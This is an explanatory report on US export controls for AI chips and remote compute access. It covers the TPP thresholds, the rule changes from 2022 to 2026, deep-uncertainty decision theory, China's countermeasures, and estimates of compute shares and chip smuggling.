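# Deciding on Export Controls for AI Chips and Cloud Access under Deep Uncertainty

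## How AI chips and rented computing power came under export control

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that ban foreign sales of the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence, or allow them only with permission. The United States introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, aimed at China, and has rewritten them several times since. In November 2026 it extended them to *remote access*, which means using chips in a data centre elsewhere over a network, usually by renting them. The controls' stated purpose, to keep rival armed forces and intelligence services from using American computing power, has stayed roughly the same.

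Specialists disagree about whether the controls achieve this. Some expect them to hold China back for years, and others expect them mainly to speed the growth of a Chinese chip industry. Decision theorists call this condition *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Governments still have to choose. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, but the rules do not all lead to the same policy on chips.

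### What an AI chip is, and who can make one

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw images in video games. GPUs also suit AI because the core of AI work is multiplying grids of numbers, which a GPU can split among thousands of small cores working at the same time (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An ordinary processor has far fewer cores and does the same work much more slowly.

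Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them. To train a model, they run data through it repeatedly and adjust its *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. To run the finished model, they hold the weights fixed and compute an answer to each request, which takes little computing power for one request but a lot for a billion. The field calls the computing power used for both *compute*. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the largest models' demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, whereas by their own measurement the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled only every 1.43 years. Developers make up the difference chiefly by buying or renting more chips. A government that wants to limit a rival's compute therefore has to consider the number of chips the rival gets as well as their quality.

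Few firms can supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Its American competitors AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues do not think they have narrowed it enough for many buyers to switch. Huawei makes the best Chinese alternative. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

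Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits, and on other tools from Japanese and American firms. American controls cover such equipment as well as chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, using ASML's machines as the example. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own restrictions. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) thought that if Washington began to restrict chip sales to its own allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further bans on equipment or stop limiting the servicing of machines already in China. In the worst case, the two countries might lift existing restrictions, and Chinese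 chipmakers could then catch up quickly.

### Licences, and the reach of American law

The basic instrument is the *licence requirement*, a rule that an export may go ahead only with government permission. How much it restricts exports depends largely on the review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case judgement. The same chip can face all three, depending on where it is going and who owns the buyer. Under the October 2023 version of the controls, officials would generally approve an application for a country where they feared only diversion (the movement of chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one). They would generally refuse one for China or for a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, because the test is where the parent company has its headquarters.

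American export law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. The U.S. Code lets the President control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether or not the seller is American, as long as the item is subject to US jurisdiction. The *foreign direct product rule* greatly expands the range of foreign-made items that meet this condition. For example, under a version that Congress wrote for Iran in 2024, a foreign-made item is covered if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major components are. Practically every factory that makes advanced chips uses American tools, so the version for AI chips covers nearly all of them, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider broad use of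 the rule against allies diplomatically and strategically risky.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To write a licence requirement, officials need a line between chips that count and chips that do not. They draw it with a measure called *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the official definition. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.)

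TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, which is 3.3 times the main control threshold of 4,800. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the H100's TPP as its unit of computing capacity, the "H100-equivalent".

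The formula includes bit length because chips trade precision for speed. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip supports several precisions, its highest score counts.

TPP is still a narrow measure. It records a theoretical peak, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that chips can hold the clock speed behind such figures only briefly before they overheat. It also leaves out the size and speed of the chip's memory, which limit the chip's performance in much AI work. A manufacturer that wants to sell the best possible chip below the control threshold can therefore improve the memory without raising the chip's TPP.

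### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a TPP of 4,800 or more (a name BIS adopted later) and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The second condition made sense because training a large model means linking thousands of chips, but it left an obvious loophole. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to the originals.

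A year later BIS closed that route. The October 2023 revision dropped the test of connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. This was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few restricted ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that factories can print, has a density of 5.92. A chip half that size with half the TPP has the same density, so it would still need a licence. Exporters could still send a lower tier of chips to China if they notified BIS and officials raised no objection within 25 days.

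The revision also extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and much of Central Asia, because officials feared that chips would be re-exported from there to China. BIS asked for public comments on firms that rent out computing power but did not yet impose any requirements on them. In most cases, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still lawfully rent time on one in another country.

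The *AI Diffusion Rule* was much more ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with controls on both chips and the weights of certain advanced models. It sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. All other countries faced caps, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy express as up to 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, or double that if the government signed an agreement with Washington. Trusted American cloud companies could exceed the caps but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

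Small buyers in the middle group needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed each of them 26,900,000 TPP a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted a limit of about 300 H100s, partly because a company could set up several shell firms and collect an allowance for each.

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration, under pressure from industry and from governments that disliked their place in the ranking, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No replacement came for eighteen months. In the meantime the text stayed in the regulations, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied, particularly where it had restated older guidance.

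During the same months, the government reversed itself on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. Sales stopped, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the administration agreed to let sales proceed in return for 15% of the revenue. No published threshold changed during this period. By January 2026 BIS had gone further and opened case-by-case licensing for the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, on paper, the best chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip open to China when that was the H20, and 3.54 times when it was the H200.

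The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order, but it concerns the same chips. It does four things:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.
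- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
- Chip factories and packaging firms, TSMC above all, have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is not a controlled AI chip.
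- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The five-country requirement has a large exemption. It does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that certain reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this heading, while a Malaysian competitor across the road has to apply for one. Officials evidently trust ownership more than geography. (The exemption also gives American cloud firms a commercial advantage in five growing markets, whether or not anyone intended it.)

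In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force round after round of new controls. Brazil's place on the list shows that officials had come to worry about smuggling moving there, though it doesn't show that it had.

The repeal was partial. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US controls can still apply to chips made abroad. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 on provisions that are already in force.

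### Who decides, and by what standard

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists the main statutes governing American exports, and describes balancing security and competitiveness as a problem that Congress and the executive have struggled with for decades. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act gives the power to the President, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it through BIS. In practice, other parts of the government can make the main decisions. BIS's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), took the unusual step of crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself,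 with writing the rule and directing its release.

The Act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code, sets the legal standard. The United States is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary either to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or to significantly further American foreign policy. According to the statement, national security also requires American leadership in science and manufacturing, which in turn requires American firms to compete abroad, so officials must keep evaluating how the controls affect that leadership. The statement describes controls as most effective when many countries apply them together, and generally less effective when one country alone applies them to goods widely available elsewhere.

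Almost every clause of this requires a forecast. Officials have to predict how much these chips would add to China's military strength, whether other suppliers or China's own will fill the gap, and whether lost sales will weaken the American firms whose lead the controls are meant to protect. The Act does not specify how sure officials must be of their answers, or what to do when competent people reach opposite ones.

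The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed some of these questions publicly in 2023, when it answered comments on the first controls. One commenter cited the agency's duty of full consideration and asked for formal input from industry on the economic effects. BIS agreed that such input could help with its annual report to Congress. To commenters who warned of lost revenue and Chinese retaliation, it replied that it takes such concerns into account but that they "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. It conceded that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, promised to watch for this and adjust, and asked for evidence. It also defended acting before consulting widely, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That argument is fair, since advance notice lets buyers defeat this kind of policy, but acting first also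 means that the analysis tends to come after the decision.

The government has only a weak duty to assess the costs and benefits of export controls. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to do so for significant regulations, and its exception for military and foreign affairs does not cover exports of non-defence goods. But the order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these rules from the ordinary form of judicial review and from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. Because no proposal is required, agencies also don't have to analyse the effects on small businesses.

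The law required BIS to consider the economy fully but let it decide how, and the H200 rule of January 2026 shows how little written analysis can result. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS classed the rule as significant under the executive order, invoked the exemption from notice and comment, and stated that it had prepared no analysis of the effects on small businesses. It gave figures only for paperwork costs, expecting 100 more licence applications a year and an extra 28.3 hours of form-filling. The notice contains no estimate of what the chips would add to Chinese capabilities, of what Nvidia would earn, or of how either might change if the forecasts behind the rule proved wrong. Officials may well have weighed these things in private.

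## What makes the uncertainty about these controls deep

The forecasts needed to decide on chip controls are harder to agree on than the routine forecasts of insurers and weather offices, partly because nobody knows the odds and partly because the people affected by the controls change their behaviour in response.

### Known odds, unknown odds and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used *risk* for situations with known odds. A gambler can calculate the odds of a dice throw, and an insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases too unusual to belong to any such group, where people can only form a judgement. Chip controls are such a case, because superpowers have not tried to deny rivals computing power often enough for anyone to estimate the odds from past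 attempts. Later writers have used terms such as "hard" and "radical" uncertainty, which *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) treats as broadly equivalent to Knight's term.

An obvious reply is that a sensible person can always turn a judgement into a probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice in which people's decisions fit no probability at all. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and can bet on its colour:

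| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Bet A wins with probability 1/3 and B wins if the ball is black, so anyone who prefers A must think the probability of black is below 1/3. Bet D wins with probability 2/3 and C wins unless the ball is black, so anyone who prefers D must think the probability of black is above 1/3. No single probability satisfies both conditions. People choose the bets with known odds each time, and many stick with their choices even after someone explains the conflict. Some theorists regard this as an error that people should correct, and others think it reasonable to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

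Ellsberg's urn is still a much easier problem than chip controls, because the player knows the three colours and the prizes, and betting doesn't change the urn's contents.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave the definition of deep uncertainty that most of the field now uses. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how the main forces at work affect one another, the probabilities to attach to the model's variables, or how to value the outcomes.

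Knight and Ellsberg dealt mainly with probabilities. The definition of deep uncertainty is broader because it also includes values and because disagreement is enough to meet it. Two ministries that are each certain of their own forecast are together in deep uncertainty if their forecasts conflict.

Deep uncertainty is also less than total ignorance. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel describe a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, with five levels between them. People know how fast AI chips are, who makes them and roughly what they cost. They can also list the main ways chip controls might turn out, which they could not do in total ignorance.

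More research can narrow some of these disagreements. Lempert and colleagues think scientists might agree closely enough on a physical quantity, such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, to convince any reasonable person. They don't expect such agreement on the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Chip policy involves both kinds of question. Engineers can measure the memory bandwidth of a Huawei chip, but not how good Huawei's chips will be in 2030.

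Lempert and colleagues expect that, where the evidence allows it, the parties will pick whatever probabilities best support the policy they already favour. A company that sells chips has an incentive to believe that China could easily replace them, and an official who has spent years building the controls has an incentive to believe the opposite, even if both are honest. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that experts who offer predictions under these conditions can undermine trust in expertise.

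### Four links from fewer chips to greater security

Supporters of the controls expect them to reduce the number of chips that reach the rival, leaving it with less compute. They expect its AI to fall behind as a result, and this lag to make the country that imposed the controls safer.

Moderate disagreement about each link produces a large disagreement about the whole chain. Suppose that an optimist gives each link an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones have held, and a sceptic gives each one 50%. The optimist then puts the chance that the whole chain holds at 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the sceptic puts it at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. (The percentages are only for illustration, and in reality a link can hold in part.)

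It is hard to measure whether fewer chips arrive, because customs officers can count only legal exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide either ability. In The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire*, one expert argues that the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will. Another says that no system of controls is leakproof, and that the aim should be to keep evasion costly, risky and small. Counting seizures wouldn't show which expert is right, because seizures rise both when smuggling grows and when enforcement improves.

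Even if shipments fall sharply, compute may fall less, because Chinese companies can use more of the weaker chips they can still buy, turn to Huawei, or rent chips abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on the others, and that denying China finished chips gives it more reason to build a supply chain free of American technology. The main dispute is over how fast this *substitution*, the replacement of denied chips with domestic chips or chips from other suppliers, can happen. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, expects it to be slow because Chinese chips have lower memory bandwidth, weaker chip-to-chip links and immature software, and because China lacks extreme-ultraviolet equipment. ITIF (2025), a think tank that focuses on technology and competitiveness, argues that the controls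 speed up substitution by giving Chinese chipmakers both a motive and a market.

The figures on the performance gap can't settle the disagreement between FDD and ITIF. Del Sozzo and colleagues state that their estimates assume the controls are effective and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip, which is what FDD and ITIF disagree about. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened without the controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that with free access to the best tools, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have become a major producer of advanced chips, and that Western firms would probably have invested less as a result. On this view, even fast Chinese progress today could be slower than it would have been without the controls. That may well be true, but a supporter of the controls could make the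 same argument at almost any level of Chinese success.

According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as algorithms improve and compute gets cheaper. If Chinese developers, with a fifth of the compute, benefit from that trend as much as American developers do, they can afford a given capability about eight months later (log 5 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.7 years).

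But this calculation gives only the delay in reaching a capability that someone else already has. American developers also benefit from falling costs, and can use their larger supply of compute for work that Chinese developers can't yet attempt. China could then match each American model within a year and still never lead. Segal also raises the possibility that the gap between leaders and followers might widen by itself if advanced models can help develop their successors. In that case, an eight-month delay would grow much longer.

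The best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek, is ambiguous in the same way. International Center for Law & Economics (2025) treats its R1 model, which was competitive though not leading, as a sign of how well Chinese firms adapt. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. FDD replies that DeepSeek's flagship models depended on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad, and that Chinese founders say the export controls are the main constraint on their growth. These claims could all be true, since DeepSeek's engineers may have become more efficient because of the controls and still have built less than they would have with more chips.

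Whether a lag matters for security depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier labs think superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. The International Center for Law & Economics contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the analyst Ben Thompson. Amodei predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026–27. Thompson doubts that controls can hold if such progress takes a decade or longer, since China could build its own chip industry by then. An eight-month lead could be decisive if AI capabilities jump suddenly, but it might matter little if armies need ten years to adopt what the models can already do.

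Experience with the Soviet Union suggests that more data may not answer these questions in time. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes how the CIA struggled to measure the effect of Western technology on Soviet power, despite enormous demand in Washington for such assessments. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. In 1986, when the Western embargo was more than 35 years old, a CIA report put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and mostly blamed Soviet production and management. Officials working on AI chips have to make each decision within months, and the clearest evidence on the last link would be a crisis or a war, which would come too late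 to help them.

### Disagreement about what the controls are for

Even if people had answers to all these questions, they would still disagree about the controls because they want different things from them. Some want a military lead over China. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* describes advocates who consider it prudent to limit China's access to advanced compute even at clear and mounting economic cost. ITIF cares much more about the market share of American firms, and objects that the government changed the rules after Nvidia had designed chips to comply with them. Others mainly want a safer pace of AI development or calmer relations between the two nuclear powers.

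These aims can conflict. In January 2026, for example, Washington decided to license H200 sales to China case by case. If Chinese companies buy the chips, Nvidia earns money and keeps customers who might otherwise move to Huawei, so the policy helps protect American market share. It probably fails to protect the military lead, unless the leverage Washington gains from China's dependence on American chips outweighs the help the chips give the Chinese army. It may calm relations between the two countries. Its effect on the pace of AI is unclear, since the sales give China the means to race but may also make an agreement between the two countries easier to reach.

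Even people who share an aim can want different controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that could loosen restrictions on China in return for verifiable assurances. Someone who wants to slow AI down everywhere would value a control partly because a government can trade it for such assurances, but someone who wants to slow only China down would see that trade as a defeat.

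Disagreement about aims also makes it hard to say when a policy has failed. FDD answers the criticism that the controls have not stopped China from building frontier models by saying that they were meant only to slow and degrade Chinese progress. That is a fair account of the purpose, but the claim that China is progressing more slowly than it otherwise would is much easier to make and harder to test. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes a similar purpose, slowing Chinese AI to give the United States more time, but concludes that export controls alone will largely fail to achieve it. The US government has added to the confusion by taking a 15% share of H20 revenue, which gave it a financial interest in sales that earlier officials had tried to prevent.

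### A rival that changes the odds

Decision theorists call a choice a *game against nature* when the outcome depends on something the decision doesn't affect, such as the weather. A farmer who digs a drain does not make rain more likely. Chip controls are different because Chinese officials and companies respond to what Washington does. An analyst therefore has to estimate P(China can replace the chips | policy), the probability that China can replace the chips given the policy, separately for each policy. A ban may raise that probability.

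There is evidence that companies respond in this way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses raised their research spending by 49.1%. That rule covered different products in a different period, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the response today, but an increase is still plausible.

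Some researchers have modelled the interaction as a game. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Yoon, Oh and colleagues found in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026) that overly strict controls speed up the development of domestic chips, while overly lax ones invite evasion. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* emphasises American leverage instead. It uses a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The United States chooses how strict to be, on a continuous scale, and China then reacts. To choose well, the United States must predict how China would react to each level of strictness and pick the level that leads to the best result.

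A toy version (not taken from either study) shows how a middle level can come out best. Suppose that the rival wants 100 units of compute. The government chooses a strictness *s*, from 0 for free sale to 1 for complete denial. The rival still obtains 100(1 − *s*) units of foreign chips, whether it buys them legally or slips through a loose rule. It also replaces part of the missing 100*s* units with chips made at home. A tighter control gives domestic chipmakers a larger protected market, so let the share that they replace grow with strictness and equal *bs*. The rival's total compute is then

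C(*s*) = 100(1 − *s*) + 100*bs*²

Here *b* is the share of its needs that the rival could meet by itself if completely cut off. If *b* is 0.3, the rival has 57.5 units when *s* is 0.5 and only 30 under complete denial, so complete denial works best. If *b* is 0.8, the rival has 70 units when *s* is 0.5 and 80 under complete denial. The best strictness in that case is 1 ÷ (2*b*), or 0.625, which leaves the rival with 68.75 units. Complete denial stops being the best choice once *b* rises above 0.5.

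Modelling the rival's response shows which number matters, but it doesn't make the uncertainty any less deep. The disagreement between FDD and ITIF is largely about that number, *b*. The value of *b* also changes with time. A rival that can replace 30% of its chips in the first few years might replace 80% after ten, so the strictness that works best for the next two years could be wrong for the next decade. The toy model also measures success only by the rival's compute, ignoring the other aims, and leaves out allies and chip companies. It lets the rival respond only by making chips at home, whereas Yea (2024), of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, models China answering American chip controls with restrictions on raw materials.

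### How China, firms and allies have responded

China had begun to use that second response before 2025. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the chip and defence industries use. In April 2025 it began requiring case-by-case licences to export seven *rare earths*, a group of metals. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, and two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, are critical to the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The April requirement came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so it was probably aimed more at the tariffs than at the chip controls.

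In October 2025 Beijing added more elements to the list and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to businesses in which they own at least half. After talks with Washington, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as preserving part of the deal that followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that sales to American military users remain illegal.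 The April 2025 licensing requirements also remain in force.

A two-month suspension gives Beijing a regular opportunity to respond to whatever Washington does next. An official considering a stricter chip rule in December 2026 therefore has to forecast its effect on both Chinese AI and the supply of magnets for American missiles. The United States has escalated too, by adding more Chinese companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts an average of 10 additions a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of these additions punished companies for helping Russia evade sanctions, so the figures overstate how much of the escalation concerns competition with China.

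Chip firms also respond to the rules, and not always in the same direction. Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which BIS judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. By November 2026, Nvidia was adding its own restrictions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company had told data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

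Allies have their own interests, and pressure from Washington can damage the cooperation the controls depend on. Western countries coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard then harder now* (2025) notes that CoCom enjoyed highly favourable conditions and still suffered from mistrust, jealousy and violations. In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. When Washington lost patience with its allies' enforcement, it applied its own controls to them, which caused political crises within the alliances.

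Beijing's most surprising response has been to refuse chips that Washington was willing to sell. In August 2025, just weeks after the United States decided to let H20 sales resume, Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip. They partly relaxed this policy in July 2026, telling firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be allowed to buy some H200s. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reported that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, reported that companies could use the H200s only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*,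 cites analysts who saw the change as temporary relief for a shortage of training compute, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

This arrangement gives Chinese developers American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and its competitors. It also weakens the common argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, since Beijing can decide how dependent its companies become. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington can ban sales by itself, but sales require a willing seller, a willing buyer and Beijing's permission.

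## What is known about the effects of the controls

Researchers know more about how export controls affect China's chip supply and AI models than about how they affect US security. Customs records, court documents and company announcements give a rough idea of how many chips reach China and how many its factories make, and testers can examine Chinese models directly. It is much harder to tell how much of what this evidence shows is due to the controls. Nobody has measured whether weaker Chinese AI makes the United States safer.

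### Where the world's computing power is

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records show fairly well where the world's supply goes. The research group Epoch AI combines such records with estimates of China's own production in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies. In October 2026 the group estimated that 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share is growing. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore little more than half as powerful as the average chip worldwide (10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56).

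Segal's figure of 15% for China in May 2025 covers large clusters, whereas the newer estimate covers all the chips each country has acquired, so the difference between them doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The cluster data also include only verified Chinese systems and therefore give a lower bound, as the Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out in February.

National shares also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include them by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Another ChinaTalk writer then estimated the compute that China's AI workloads need, and also got 2.8 million. This match is weak evidence that the figure is right, because ChinaTalk published the second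 estimate a day after the first and its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. The rented part is large by any estimate. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that American cloud chips could add more than 60% to the compute China has at home.

Part of the gap between 72% and 10% would probably have existed even if Nvidia had been free to sell China anything, because American companies have far more money to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

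### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The dispute is now about how many chips are being smuggled.

Investigators can trace individual shipments for only a tiny part of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from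 Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Other researchers start from known smuggling cases and estimate how many they have missed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) used a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

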